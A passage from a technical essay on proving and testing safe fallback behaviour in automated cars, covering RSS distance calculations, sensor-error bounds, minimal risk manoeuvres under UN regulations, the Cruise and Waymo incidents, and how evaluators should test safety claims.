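Overestimating the gap reduces the safety margin by the same number of metres, but an error in speed has a larger effect. If the lead vehicle's speed is measured as 32 m/s when it is really 30 m/s, the checker computes its stopping distance as 64 m instead of 56.25 m, which makes the safe distance 7.8 m too short. Underestimating the ego vehicle's own speed by 1 m/s makes the safe distance 5.6 m too short. The two speed errors can partly cancel if the car measures the difference in speed directly, for instance by radar, and adds it to its own speed to get the lead vehicle's speed. Underestimating its own speed by 1 m/s then lowers both speeds by 1 m/s, and the safe distance is only 1.9 m too short.

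Late detection is often a side effect of reducing noise. Tracking software averages several measurements to get a steadier speed estimate, but the average lags when the lead vehicle brakes. With a lag of 0.5 s and braking at 8 m/s², the estimate is 4 m/s too high. The designer has to include this lag in the response time or allow for it as a speed error.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) requires the system to detect an object with stable confidence, not just once, while the car is still further away than its stopping distance. In the reference case, that distance is 95.3 m when the object is a stationary vehicle. If stable detection comes at 80 m, the car hits the vehicle at 13.6 m/s (49 km/h).

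The paper also warns that a sudden drop in confidence could end a braking manoeuvre too early. Suppose the ego vehicle started from 39.1 m and has slowed to 20 m/s when the lead vehicle disappears from its data for half a second. If it releases the brakes for that half second, it travels 10 m further than planned and hits the lead vehicle at 11 m/s. A designer can make the fallback keep braking for a while after an object disappears, but the car then also brakes longer for falsely detected objects.

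### When the policy and the checker share a mistake

A common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Krasowski and colleagues give the lane-change agent and its checker the same information about the surrounding vehicles. This is harmless in their simulation, which treats the recorded positions as correct. On a real road, both components would probably read the same object list, in which the perception software records the positions and speeds of nearby road users, so one error in that list could defeat both.

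In the earlier example, the checker rejected a change to the left lane because a car in that lane was only 25 m behind. If the list omits that car, the lane appears free, so the policy proposes the change, the checker approves it, and the fallback never starts. A more careful distance formula wouldn't help, because each component worked correctly given the list.

The obvious remedy is to give the checker its own sensing channel. For instance, the checker could measure distances with radar while the policy uses cameras. Radar works in fog that blocks a camera's view, though metal objects such as barriers can interfere with its readings. If both signals pass through the same tracking software, a fault there can still make both fail.

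If two channels each miss one relevant vehicle in 1,000 and fail independently, they both miss the same vehicle once in a million encounters. But if heavy spray blinds both channels in one encounter in 10,000, the combined rate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. A third channel that fails in the same spray would hardly lower that rate. Koopman and colleagues mention high-definition maps as a way to reduce the effect of correlated sensor failures. A map can confirm where the road and its barriers are, but it doesn't show moving cars.

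The designer also has to decide what the car does when the channels disagree. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports a vehicle, it misses fewer vehicles but also brakes for the false alarms of both channels. With three independent channels, the car can follow the majority. If each channel again misses one vehicle in 1,000, at least two channels miss the same vehicle about three times in a million.

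Disagreement between sensors can also warn of a perception error. Hasuo describes proposals to check different kinds of perception data for inconsistencies and to use the confidence scores of neural networks. In the lane-change example, if the radar picks up an echo from a lane that appears empty on camera, a checker could reject the lane change until the two sensors agree.

### Adding error bounds to the formula

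If a measurement error has a known limit, the checker can assume the worst values that fit the measurement. Let e_d, e_r and e_f be the largest errors in the gap, the ego vehicle's speed and the lead vehicle's speed. The measured gap then has to be at least:

d(v_r + e_r, v_f − e_f) + e_d

Here d is the RSS distance for the corrected speeds. With errors of up to 1 m in the gap, 0.2 m/s in the ego vehicle's speed and 1 m/s in the lead vehicle's, the reference distance grows from 39.1 m to 44.9 m. The increase is acceptable, and the proof holds for every error within these limits.

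Kobayashi and colleagues automated this step for a general class of controllers. Their software takes a proven controller and a description of the possible errors and works out which true states are compatible with each perceived state. It then looks for an action that is safe in all of those true states. In the pool example, a reading of 29 °C means the water is between 26 and 32 °C, so heating by 4 to 8 °C is safe in every case. If the thermometer could be wrong by more than 5 °C, no amount of heating would be safe for every possible temperature. The designer would then need a better sensor or a less strict safety requirement.

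*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) applies the same idea to learned perception. A "perception contract" specifies which outputs the perception system may produce for each true state. For each output, the software finds the compatible states and passes the riskiest one to the controller. In a lane-keeping example, that is the state furthest from the lane centre. In car following, it would be the shortest gap with the slowest lead vehicle. The paper proves that the corrected system stays within its safe states, provided the real perception system satisfies the contract.

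A fixed error limit has to cover bad weather, which makes it too cautious on a clear day. *VLM-CASE* (2026) therefore adds a margin to the RSS distance that depends on how well the car can see ahead:

margin = (d_0 + τ·v)·(1 − o_f)^α

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, and o_f is forward visibility on a scale from 0 to 1. The designer chooses d_0, τ and α, with α no greater than 1. For example, with d_0 = 5 m, τ = 0.5 s and α = 0.5, a car at 30 m/s adds no margin in perfect visibility, 10 m at a visibility of 0.75 and 20 m at zero visibility. The first quarter of lost visibility adds half of the full margin, which is sensible if the car should be cautious at the first signs of poor visibility. But the margin only lengthens the gap to a vehicle the car has detected. It also depends on a correct visibility estimate, and a dirty camera might spoil both the estimate and the detection.

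Timing errors can be handled in a similar way. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) studies a car that can send its trajectory planning to a remote server, which saves onboard computing power but adds a delay from the wireless connection. In 500 simulation runs, the study measured how long the car took to react to a dummy object placed in front of it. In 99% of runs, the reaction took no longer than 0.319 s with the onboard planner and 0.450 s with the remote one.

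The car may use the remote planner while the gap is safe for the longer response time. When the gap is shorter than that, the car prepares its onboard planner, and it switches before the gap is too short for the onboard response time plus the switching time of 0.054 s. With the other reference values, the car would drive normally above 37.0 m, prepare between 37.0 and 33.9 m, and switch and brake below 33.9 m.

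In six simulated scenarios, the car spent less time using the remote planner in dangerous situations with Dehler and colleagues' method than with two earlier methods, though it usually also used the remote planner less overall. They measured danger by the RSS distance, so this result shows that the switching works but not whether it reduces crashes. In eight drives on real roads, the preparation stage avoided an unnecessary switch seven times and gave the car time to prepare for a necessary one six times. In four other cases, the situation became dangerous too suddenly for any preparation.

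The response times used by Dehler and colleagues are not true upper limits. At ten decisions a second, a limit that 99% of responses meet is exceeded about once every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour. Dehler and colleagues consider this acceptable for their evaluation because the next decision follows 0.1 s later and will very likely be on time. That is reasonable for isolated delays, but a network fault could slow ten decisions in a row. A hard guarantee would need a true maximum. The system could enforce one, for example, by switching to the onboard planner whenever the remote answer is late and including that wait in the response time.

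### Bounds that hold with a known probability

Many sensor errors have no fixed limit, so a probabilistic version of RSS can be used to calculate how likely the chosen action is to be safe. One such method, perceptual-uncertainty-aware RSS (PURSS), uses a set of possible situations instead of a single object list and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the confidence in the perception is then a lower bound on the probability that the permitted actions are safe. For example, if the true situation is in the set with 99.9% probability, the action is safe with at least that probability. The bound is reliable only if the confidence figure is accurate, and neural networks can produce wrong outputs with high confidence.

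Conformal prediction computes an error bound from recorded errors without assuming a particular distribution. To get a 95% bound from 99 recorded errors, an engineer takes the 95th smallest. A new error has at least a 95% probability of staying within this bound if it arises under the same conditions as the recorded ones.

Distance measurements are usually less accurate far away than close up, so a single error bound for all situations would be needlessly large at close range. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore divides the possible states into regions and computes a bound for each. Within each region, it records only the largest error along each test run, so the bounds hold for a whole run with the stated probability, even if successive errors are related. It then uses the bounds to calculate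 every state the system could reach.

*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses conformal prediction to bound another uncertain quantity, the lead vehicle's braking, from data instead of assuming a fixed worst-case value like b_f. Each 1 m/s² reduction in this bound lets the ego vehicle accelerate 1 m/s² harder in the same situation. The paper compared an ordinary conformal bound with a stricter one across 10,000 sets of calibration data. The stricter bound covered some hard braking that the ordinary one missed, but some braking exceeded both.

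The paper's guarantee doesn't directly cover braking that is correlated over time, or traffic that differs from the calibration data. Both limits matter in an emergency, because a driver who brakes harder than the bound will probably still be doing so 0.1 s later, and data from free-flowing traffic may be a poor guide to braking at the end of a queue.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) models the probability of detecting a hazard as a function of its position relative to a robot, and calculates how the safety margin grows as the robot collects more observations. If a car has a 90% chance of detecting a stationary vehicle in each camera image, and the images are independent, the chance of missing it in three images in a row is 1 in 1,000. At ten images a second, waiting for three images adds as much as 0.3 s to the response time and raises the required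 distance from 95.3 m to 107.9 m. But the images may not be independent, because a camera that fails to recognise an overturned lorry in one image will probably fail in the next two as well.

### Why noise always leaves some risk

Koopman and colleagues object that measurement noise makes a perfect proof impossible. Filtering reduces the probability that a series of measurements is wildly wrong, but there is always some chance that a run of bad measurements causes a crash. Taking enough measurements to reduce the failure rate to one in a billion hours could take longer than the car has to react.

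Suppose the errors in the measured gap follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the car takes ten independent measurements a second. With a margin of 2 m, the measured gap exceeds the true gap by more than the margin about once an hour. A margin of 3.8 m would reduce this to about once in a billion hours. A car could easily keep the larger margin, but no practical test can confirm that errors follow a normal distribution that far from the average. Some errors, such as a reflection that places a car 20 m too far away, don't follow that distribution.

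Koopman and colleagues distinguish such random noise from errors in the model of the vehicle and its surroundings. More measurements can reduce the effect of noise but can't correct a wrong model. The researchers decided against using probability distributions in the RSS formula because this could lose much of the benefit of a formal proof. Instead, they use the small operating regions described earlier, so the proof keeps fixed bounds and probability affects only the choice of region.

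### A model that includes everything the real car can do

The proof also needs a conformant model, meaning one that predicts every movement that actually happens, even if it also predicts some that never do. A single wrong number can make a model fail this condition, such as a braking value that is too high for worn brakes or a wet road.

Krasowski and colleagues describe a trade-off in setting the physical bounds for set-based prediction. If the bounds are too small, the predicted area doesn't contain the vehicle's actual movement, and the checker can approve an unsafe action. Bounds that are too large make the predicted areas fill the road, leaving the ego vehicle little room to drive.

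The effect of the assumed acceleration limit grows with the square of the prediction time. If a neighbouring car can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s², its possible positions after 2.7 s, the lane-change agent's planning horizon, extend over 58 m of road. Assuming a limit of 4 m/s² halves this to 29 m and allows many more lane changes. But if the car then brakes at 8 m/s², it ends up almost 15 m behind the predicted area, where the checker may have allowed the ego vehicle to go.

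The same condition applies to the ego vehicle. A checker often verifies a planned trajectory, but the car's steering and brakes never follow it exactly. If the car can drift 0.3 m to either side of its planned line, the checker has to treat a car 1.9 m wide as if it were 2.5 m wide. Errors along the lane need a similar allowance, and errors in both directions may be larger in a sharp evasive manoeuvre than in ordinary driving.

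If a recorded movement falls outside the prediction, the bounds are too tight. But recordings can't prove that the bounds are wide enough, for the same reason that they can't determine the value of b_f.

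## When slowing or stopping in the lane is the danger

The proof for keeping lane and distance excludes a rear collision only if the driver behind keeps a safe distance. Many drivers don't, so a designer also has to work out how hard the fallback can brake and still leave the driver behind enough room to stop.

### A rear follower who is too close

Suppose the ego vehicle and the rear follower both drive at 30 m/s, 30 m apart, which is a time gap of 1 s. The driver behind takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². That driver covers 45 m before braking and 75 m while braking, or 120 m in total. The ego vehicle therefore has to travel at least 90 m before it stops, which limits its braking to:

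30² / (2 × 90) = 5 m/s²

If the fallback brakes at the reference value of 6 m/s², the follower hits the ego vehicle after 4.1 s, at a speed difference of 9 m/s (32 km/h). At 8 m/s², which RSS still permits, the collision happens after about 3 s, at a speed difference of 15 m/s. At 4 m/s², the cars never come closer than 16.5 m.

Under RSS, the follower is at fault, who would need a gap of at least 63.75 m to be safe behind a car braking at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle could still have prevented the crash by braking more gently, if it had enough room ahead.

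### Choosing the braking rate and the distance together

A fallback that brakes more gently needs a larger gap to the vehicle ahead. In the reference case, reducing the fallback's braking from 6 m/s² to 4 m/s² raises the safe distance from 39.1 m to 79.1 m. If every car kept the safe distance, the most a lane could carry would fall from 2,450 cars an hour to 1,280.

The table shows how hard the ego vehicle can brake without being hit from behind, and how much distance it needs ahead when braking that hard, for the same following vehicle at different gaps.

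| Gap to the rear follower | Hardest safe braking | Safe distance ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 3.6 m/s² | 93.1 m |
| 15 m | 4.1 m/s² | 75.1 m |
| 20 m | 4.5 m/s² | 66.1 m |
| 30 m | 5.0 m/s² | 55.1 m |
| 45 m | 6.0 m/s² | 39.1 m |

At the three shortest gaps, the cars come closest while both are still moving, so the table uses the exact calculation for a follower with better brakes.

If the lead vehicle is 39.1 m ahead of the ego vehicle and this follower is 30 m behind, no braking rate is safe in the worst case. When the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle must brake at 6 m/s² to avoid hitting it, but braking harder than 5 m/s² causes a rear collision. At 5 m/s², the ego vehicle would hit the stopped lead vehicle at 12.7 m/s, while at 6 m/s² the follower would hit the ego vehicle at about 9 m/s. Braking harder is probably less harmful here, although the rear impact could push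 the ego vehicle into the car in front.

A designer has to resolve this conflict before the emergency by choosing the braking rate and the following distance together. One way is to measure the gap behind and lengthen the gap ahead whenever another vehicle follows too closely. In the example, the ego vehicle could slow gently from 30 to 29 m/s while the lead vehicle continues at 30. At 29 m/s, a gap of 48.5 m ahead is enough for the ego vehicle to brake at only 5 m/s², and it reaches that gap after about 10 s.

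The fallback should also brake no harder than the situation ahead requires. If the lead vehicle brakes to a stop at 3 m/s² and the ego vehicle starts 39.1 m behind it, the ego vehicle only needs to brake at 2.6 m/s² after its response time, and the follower 30 m behind has ample room. The conflict then arises only when the lead vehicle brakes very hard.

### Needless braking and rear-end collisions

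Early crash records suggest that when automated cars crash, they are usually hit from behind. Boggs, Wali and Khattak (2020) examined 113 crashes in *Exploratory analysis of automated vehicle crashes in California* and found that about 61% were rear-end collisions.

That share doesn't show that automated cars are hit from behind more often than other cars. Suppose human-driven cars have ten crashes per million miles and automated cars have five, and three in each group are hits from behind. The share is 30% for human-driven cars and 60% for automated cars, but the rate is the same. In comments to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) similarly says that crash counts alone can't be used to evaluate safety, and it wants companies to report the miles driven with the system engaged.

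NHTSA's investigations provide more direct evidence about needless braking. In December 2022 it opened one into Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car subsidiary, after three crashes in which a Cruise car braked hard and was hit from behind. Cruise recalled about 1,200 cars over the problem in August 2024. Earlier in 2022, NHTSA began investigating about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. Those cars had driver assistance, with a human in charge, and NHTSA knew of no crashes at the time. The complaints are weak evidence of how often needless braking happens, since most drivers probably never report a brief false alarm.

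A checker can add to the problem because it sometimes rejects harmless actions. If it wrongly rejects every action in one decision out of 100,000, an agent that decides every 0.4 s will start its fallback unnecessarily about once every 11 hours. Slowing at 2 m/s² until the next decision would reduce the speed by only 0.8 m/s, which a following vehicle can easily handle. Braking at 6 m/s² for two seconds would reduce it by 12 m/s.

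Needless braking can also affect cars further back. United Nations Regulation No. 157 uses the term "string instability" for cases where a following vehicle amplifies a speed change by the vehicle in front. If each driver in a line brakes 10% harder than the one ahead, braking at 2 m/s² grows to 5.2 m/s² ten cars back. The regulation therefore requires the system to restore a disrupted following distance without harsh braking, unless it needs an emergency manoeuvre.

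### The minimal risk manoeuvre in Regulation No. 157

The fallbacks described so far respond to traffic. A car also needs one for when it can't continue its trip, for instance because a sensor has failed. This fallback is called a minimal risk manoeuvre, or a "minimum risk manoeuvre" in Regulation No. 157.

The regulation assumes that someone is in the driver's seat. When the system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. It may slow down, but it may stop only if the situation requires it. If the driver doesn't respond, the manoeuvre can begin no sooner than 10 s after the request, by which time a car at 30 m/s has travelled 300 m. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, the manoeuvre may begin at once.

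The manoeuvre must stop the car in the place that reduces the risk most under the circumstances. If the car can't change lanes, it stops in its current lane. It must aim to slow at no more than 4 m/s², with exceptions for severe failures and for very brief braking that alerts the driver. The hazard lights come on at the start. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the car may not move again without manual input.

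Braking at 4 m/s², a car stops from 30 m/s in 7.5 s and 112.5 m, and the follower in the example doesn't hit it. Braking at this lower rate doesn't require a 79.1 m gap to the vehicle ahead, because the regulation allows full braking if a collision becomes imminent. But if weak brakes caused the manoeuvre, the car may not be able to brake harder, so it needs the longer gap.

Systems may drive faster than 60 km/h only if they can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. The lane change normally can't start in the first 3 s, and the car must use its indicator instead of the hazard lights while it moves over. The system must aim not to make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.7 m/s², compared with 3 m/s² in an ordinary lane change. If no vehicle is visible on the hard shoulder, the system must allow for one just beyond its sensor range, travelling at either 80 km/h or the ego vehicle's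 speed plus 40 km/h, whichever is lower.

If the vehicle behind in the new lane is no faster than the ego vehicle, it must be at least 0.7 s away, or 21 m at 30 m/s. If the ego vehicle then brakes at 4 m/s² and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks to 7.5 m at its smallest. A lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s² would need a starting gap of 45 m. The minimum gap is therefore long enough for an ordinary car but may be too short for a lorry, so a designer should probably choose a longer one.

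These values come from the text in force since January 2023. The Council of the EU lists No. 157 among the regulations with amendments up for a vote in June 2026.

### What the regulation on driverless systems adds

A driverless taxi has nobody to hand control to, so the system has to stop safely on its own. The UN forum approved a regulation on such systems in June 2026, which will be No. 185 but isn't yet in force. Under a notification from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting countries object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

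The new rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the state the car has to reach. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises proposed guidance on this state, the requirements specify when a car must reach it but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The car should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, and could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space.

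This freedom makes sense because the best place to stop depends on what has gone wrong. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might stop immediately.

The manufacturer then has to justify its choice. In meeting reports included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on the company's safety management, documented safety argument and in-service monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, such an argument could become a paperwork exercise. It also notes that a parallel draft global regulation requires systems to avoid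 unreasonable disruption to traffic flow. A company whose cars stop at every uncertainty could break that requirement even if no stop causes a crash.

Companies must report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but *ADS* (2026), from the engineering association SAE, points out that they need not report when a car reaches one in an unsafe place or when conflicts arise on the way. A regulator that counted only failed manoeuvres would miss a car that stopped as designed in the middle of a junction. The regulation also doesn't define an unsafe stopping place. SAE's separate proposal, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), asks for the guidance to make clear that systems must aim for a safe and legal stopping place after leaving their operational design domain, whether or not a human is on standby.

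The text may well change. GlobalAutoRegs lists a request for at least two more rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

### Stopping in lane, reaching the shoulder or continuing slowly

Stopping in the lane needs the least from the car, because it requires neither a free lane alongside nor sensors to the side or rear. But it leaves a stationary obstacle for everyone behind. The driver from the earlier example needs 120 m to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until that driver is 80 m away, the driver hits it at 22 m/s (79 km/h).

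The risk also grows the longer the car is stopped. Suppose 300 cars an hour come up behind it one by one, and one driver in 1,000 fails to notice it. A ten-minute stop exposes it to 50 drivers, with about a 5% chance of a collision. Hazard lights make drivers more likely to notice the car, but they don't shorten the stop.

Stopping on the shoulder takes the car out of traffic, and is usually better than stopping in the lane if the car can reach it. To get there, the car needs working side and rear sensors, and from the middle lane of a motorway it has to cross another lane. The shoulder also has to be wide enough and empty. Many city streets have no shoulder, and a car that looks for a parking space instead has to keep driving with its fault for an unknown distance.

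Continuing slowly can be safer than either if the fault allows it. A driver approaching at 30 m/s needs 63 m to slow down behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, about half the distance needed behind a stationary one. With the reference values, the slow car can stop within 15.3 m, so it can continue even if its forward sensors reach only 20 m. If it travels at 20 m/s instead, the driver behind needs only 23 m, but the car must be able to see 47 m ahead. The designer can choose a speed that suits both the remaining sensor range and the traffic, though no speed is safe if the car can't detect what is ahead or can't brake.

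### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

A car can also do harm by moving after it has stopped. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her underneath. According to the suspension order from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, it travelled about 6 m and reached 11 km/h before it stopped again.

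Cruise explained the cause in a recall notice for 950 cars, filed the following month. The software had detected the collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over to clear the lane, as it was programmed to do after a side impact. Cruise changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this one.

Pulling over is safe only if the space around and beneath the car is clear, and here it wasn't. A rule about distances to other vehicles wouldn't have helped, because the person was too close for the car to treat her as an obstacle ahead. After a collision, the car should therefore assume that someone may be in contact with it until it has evidence that nobody is. Staying put blocks a lane, but at low speed on a city street that is usually the smaller risk. The choice is harder on a motorway, where a stationary car can cause a second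 serious crash.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at the dark signals with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of a junction, forcing drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service that evening. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the company had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city and that the outage also affected mobile networks.

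Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm its choice, and the outage caused a surge of these requests. The backlog delayed some answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

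An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute for a fleet of 1,000 cars. If each car asks for help once an hour, about 17 requests arrive each minute and no car waits long. If each car instead needs help after every ten minutes of driving, the queue grows until only 200 cars are moving and the other 800 are waiting, each for 40 minutes.

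Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable fallback if the answer comes within seconds, but in this case it didn't. The design also treated each stop as a separate event, although one cause stopped many cars at once. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles every car independently.

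Hundreds of cars stopping at once could block fire engines, even if one stopped car on a side street is only a nuisance. Axios raised this danger for earthquakes, floods and fires, when an outage is likely and emergency crews need the roads. Testing the fallback on one car at a time won't reveal this problem.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It is also revising its emergency procedures and its confirmation rules, which date from its early deployment. Fewer confirmation requests mean shorter queues, but the car has to make more of the difficult decisions without a human check. During the outage, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. This fleet-wide fallback works only while the company can still communicate with its cars.

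### Choosing the fallback by situation

No single stopping place is always best, so the checker could keep several fallbacks ready. At each decision, it would check whether the car could still follow the lead vehicle, stop in its lane or reach the shoulder after a proposed action, and would approve the action if at least one of these was possible. The induction still works because the car always has a verified fallback. The car may switch to another fallback only after the checker has verified it from the car's current state.

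Each additional fallback needs its own proof. To stop on the shoulder from 30 m/s, braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 112.5 m of clear shoulder after the lane change, and the proof must assume that nobody else drives onto it before the car stops. Checking more fallbacks also takes more time, which can lengthen the decision interval and with it the safe distance.

The checker can include the vehicle behind in the same way, with an assumed reaction time and braking for its driver. It would then reject a fallback that brakes at 6 m/s² with a car 30 m behind. But another driver could tailgate so closely that no fallback passes, so the designer needs an order of priority for that case. A sensible order is to keep the proof for the vehicle ahead, and then choose the fallback with the gentlest braking that still satisfies it. The fallback then avoids a rear collision when it can, but doesn't guarantee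 that it will.

A car that chooses its response by situation can also misjudge the situation, which is a mistake that a car with one fixed response can't make. The Cruise car chose the wrong response because it misjudged the collision. If the data fit several situations, the car should choose a response that is acceptable in all of them. The Cruise car couldn't rule out a person underneath, so it should have stayed still.

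### Steering around the danger

At high speed, a car can often steer around an obstacle that it can no longer stop for. Suppose it has to move 2.2 m sideways to clear a stationary car and can accelerate sideways at up to 5 m/s², first towards the new line and then back to straighten out. The manoeuvre takes 2·√(2.2/5), or 1.33 s. With a response time of 0.5 s, a car at 30 m/s needs 55 m to steer clear, compared with 90 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². At 10 m/s it needs 18 m to steer clear and only 13 m to stop. With these values, above about 16 m/s (57 km/h) steering needs less room than braking.

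Steering also spares the driver behind a sudden stop, although it may reveal the obstacle to that driver very late. Its main drawback is that it is harder to prove safe. The checker only needs a bound on the behaviour of the vehicle ahead when the ego vehicle brakes in its lane, but for a swerve it must show that the space alongside will stay free for the whole manoeuvre, whatever the drivers there do within their limits. Swerving also pushes the tyres close to their limit, where a small error in the assumed grip can make the car slide. A swerve that starts too late or on a wet patch can turn a rear-end collision into a collision with a vehicle in the next lane.

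Regulation No. 157 permits a swerve across a lane marking only if the car has enough information about the traffic in front, beside and behind, and the swerve is at least as safe for everyone as braking. The swerve may not cause another collision or force a vehicle in the other lane to brake harder than is manageable. The system must also aim to avoid needing to swerve for any danger already within its sensor range, so a manufacturer can't use steering to justify short following distances.

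### Learned fallback strategies

Engineers may not think of every useful fallback, so some researchers use software to find them. *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios* (Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues, 2022) describes two policies trained for the same task, a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic. All cars start at 20 m/s, and each policy controls only the ego vehicle's acceleration, between −4 and 2 m/s². It loses 5 points for a collision and 0.1 points for every time step, so faster turns score higher.

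The first policy learned to speed up and turn before the first oncoming car. The second policy trained on the same task with an additional penalty for driving like the first:

penalty = −α / (M + δ)

Here M measures how much the two policies' speeds differ over a run, α is 1 and δ is 0.1. A policy that copied the first exactly would lose 10 points, twice the penalty for a collision. The second policy therefore learned to slow down and turn between the oncoming cars.

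The researchers then enlarged the collision zone around the first oncoming car by 50% to imitate a worse sensor reading. The first policy now led to a collision, while the second stayed safe. The second policy is an alternative to stopping because the ego vehicle completes the turn instead of waiting in the junction.

The experiment covers only one junction and one kind of disturbance, which affected the car that the first policy passes most closely. A poor reading of the second oncoming car might have made the fallback the riskier choice. The result also depends on α, because the second policy copied the first when α was too small. Lecerf and colleagues give no formal guarantee for either policy, and leave to future work how the car should decide when to switch. In an emergency, that decision matters as much as the fallback itself, because a car that has already accelerated into the junction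 may no longer be able to slow down and pass behind the first car.

A designer can still use a learned fallback and keep the proof if the checker tests the fallback like any other proposal. It then adds options when stopping would be dangerous, but the guarantee covers only the cases in which the checker can verify the fallback in time.

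## Testing the guarantee and monitoring its assumptions

A company that claims its car has a safe fallback is making several claims at once: that the proof is correct, that the real car matches the model in the proof, and that other road users stay within the assumed limits. An evaluator should examine these claims separately, in this order:

1. List the premises, and note for each one whether the software enforces it, engineers have tested it, or the company assumes it.
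2. Check the proof, and check that the code does what the proof describes.
3. Test whether the real car and real traffic fit the model.
4. Search for situations in which the system fails.
5. Measure how often the fallback engages and what happens when it does.

The list of premises comes first because the later results are hard to interpret without it. For example, a crash refutes the guarantee only if every premise held at the time.

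### Premises and proof

Each premise needs a number that someone can test. For example, engineers can test on a track whether "the brakes reach 6 m/s² within 0.5 s of the lead vehicle's braking, including the wait for the next decision", but "the car responds in time" is too vague to test.

When checking the proof, the evaluator should ask whether every approved action ends in a state from which the fallback still works, and for how long. A machine-checked proof, like the one of RSS in KeYmaera X, removes most doubt about the reasoning. The evaluator still has to compare the model in the proof with the program in the car, because a programmer can make a mistake when implementing the model.

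### Why zero collisions prove little

If a car has a probability p of colliding in each of N independent trials, its chance of completing all of them without a collision is (1 − p)^N. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so after N collision-free trials the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision probability per trial is about 3/N.

An agent that completes 1,000 test scenes of 12 s each without a collision could still collide in 0.3% of such scenes. The scenes add up to only 3.3 hours of driving, so the test can't rule out a rate of almost one collision an hour. If many of the scenes come from the same stretch of traffic, they aren't independent, and the evidence is even weaker.

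Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if an event has probability p, below 0.1, and a tester takes 1/p independent samples, the chance of never seeing the event is at least e⁻², or about 14%. For small p, the chance is about 37%. A car that crashes once in a million hours on average therefore has a good chance of completing a million-hour test without a crash, in which case the test can't distinguish it from a car that never crashes.

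They put human drivers' fatal accident rate at one per million hours. At an average of 30 mph, a million hours is 30 million miles, and the 3/N rule raises this to 90 million miles without a fatal accident. They argue that society will expect automated cars to be a thousand times safer, which raises the two figures to 30 billion and 90 billion miles.

Large fleets have brought the human rate within reach of testing, since Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles by 2026, but the stricter target is still far away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the count must restart whenever a line of the planning software changes, because the change may have introduced a new failure. This is probably too strict for a small correction, but a company that wants to keep counting its old miles should have to explain why they are still relevant. A proven fallback helps because retraining the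 policy doesn't affect the proof, although changing the checker, the brakes or the perception software might.

Some companies count disengagements, when a safety driver takes over, because they happen more often than crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a car can avoid disengagements by driving on easy roads, and that near-accidents may be a poor guide to the rare, difficult cases. They also doubt lists of test scenarios, because developers may tune the car to pass those scenarios without making it safer in similar ones. An evaluator can reduce this problem by keeping some scenarios secret.

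### A simulator validated for one policy

A simulator can test a policy over billions of miles, but the results are useful only if it predicts real accidents correctly. Suppose engineers confirm that it predicts one policy's accident probability to within one in a billion, then replace that policy. The new policy has a one in 100 million probability of doing something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. If the simulated drivers don't get confused, the simulator misses these crashes, even though their probability is ten times the permitted error. The simulator was still accurate for the old policy, which never behaved that way.

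Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy. This is a serious problem for reinforcement learning because every round of training produces a new policy. Training in the simulator can also favour manoeuvres that work only because the simulated drivers are unrealistic.

Simulator results are more reliable for narrower questions. A simulator can test whether the fallback brakes when the gap falls to 39.1 m, since this depends on the software and a simple model of motion, both of which engineers can check on a test track. Its predictions of whether other drivers will make room for the car are less reliable because it may model human behaviour incorrectly.

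### Conformance tests

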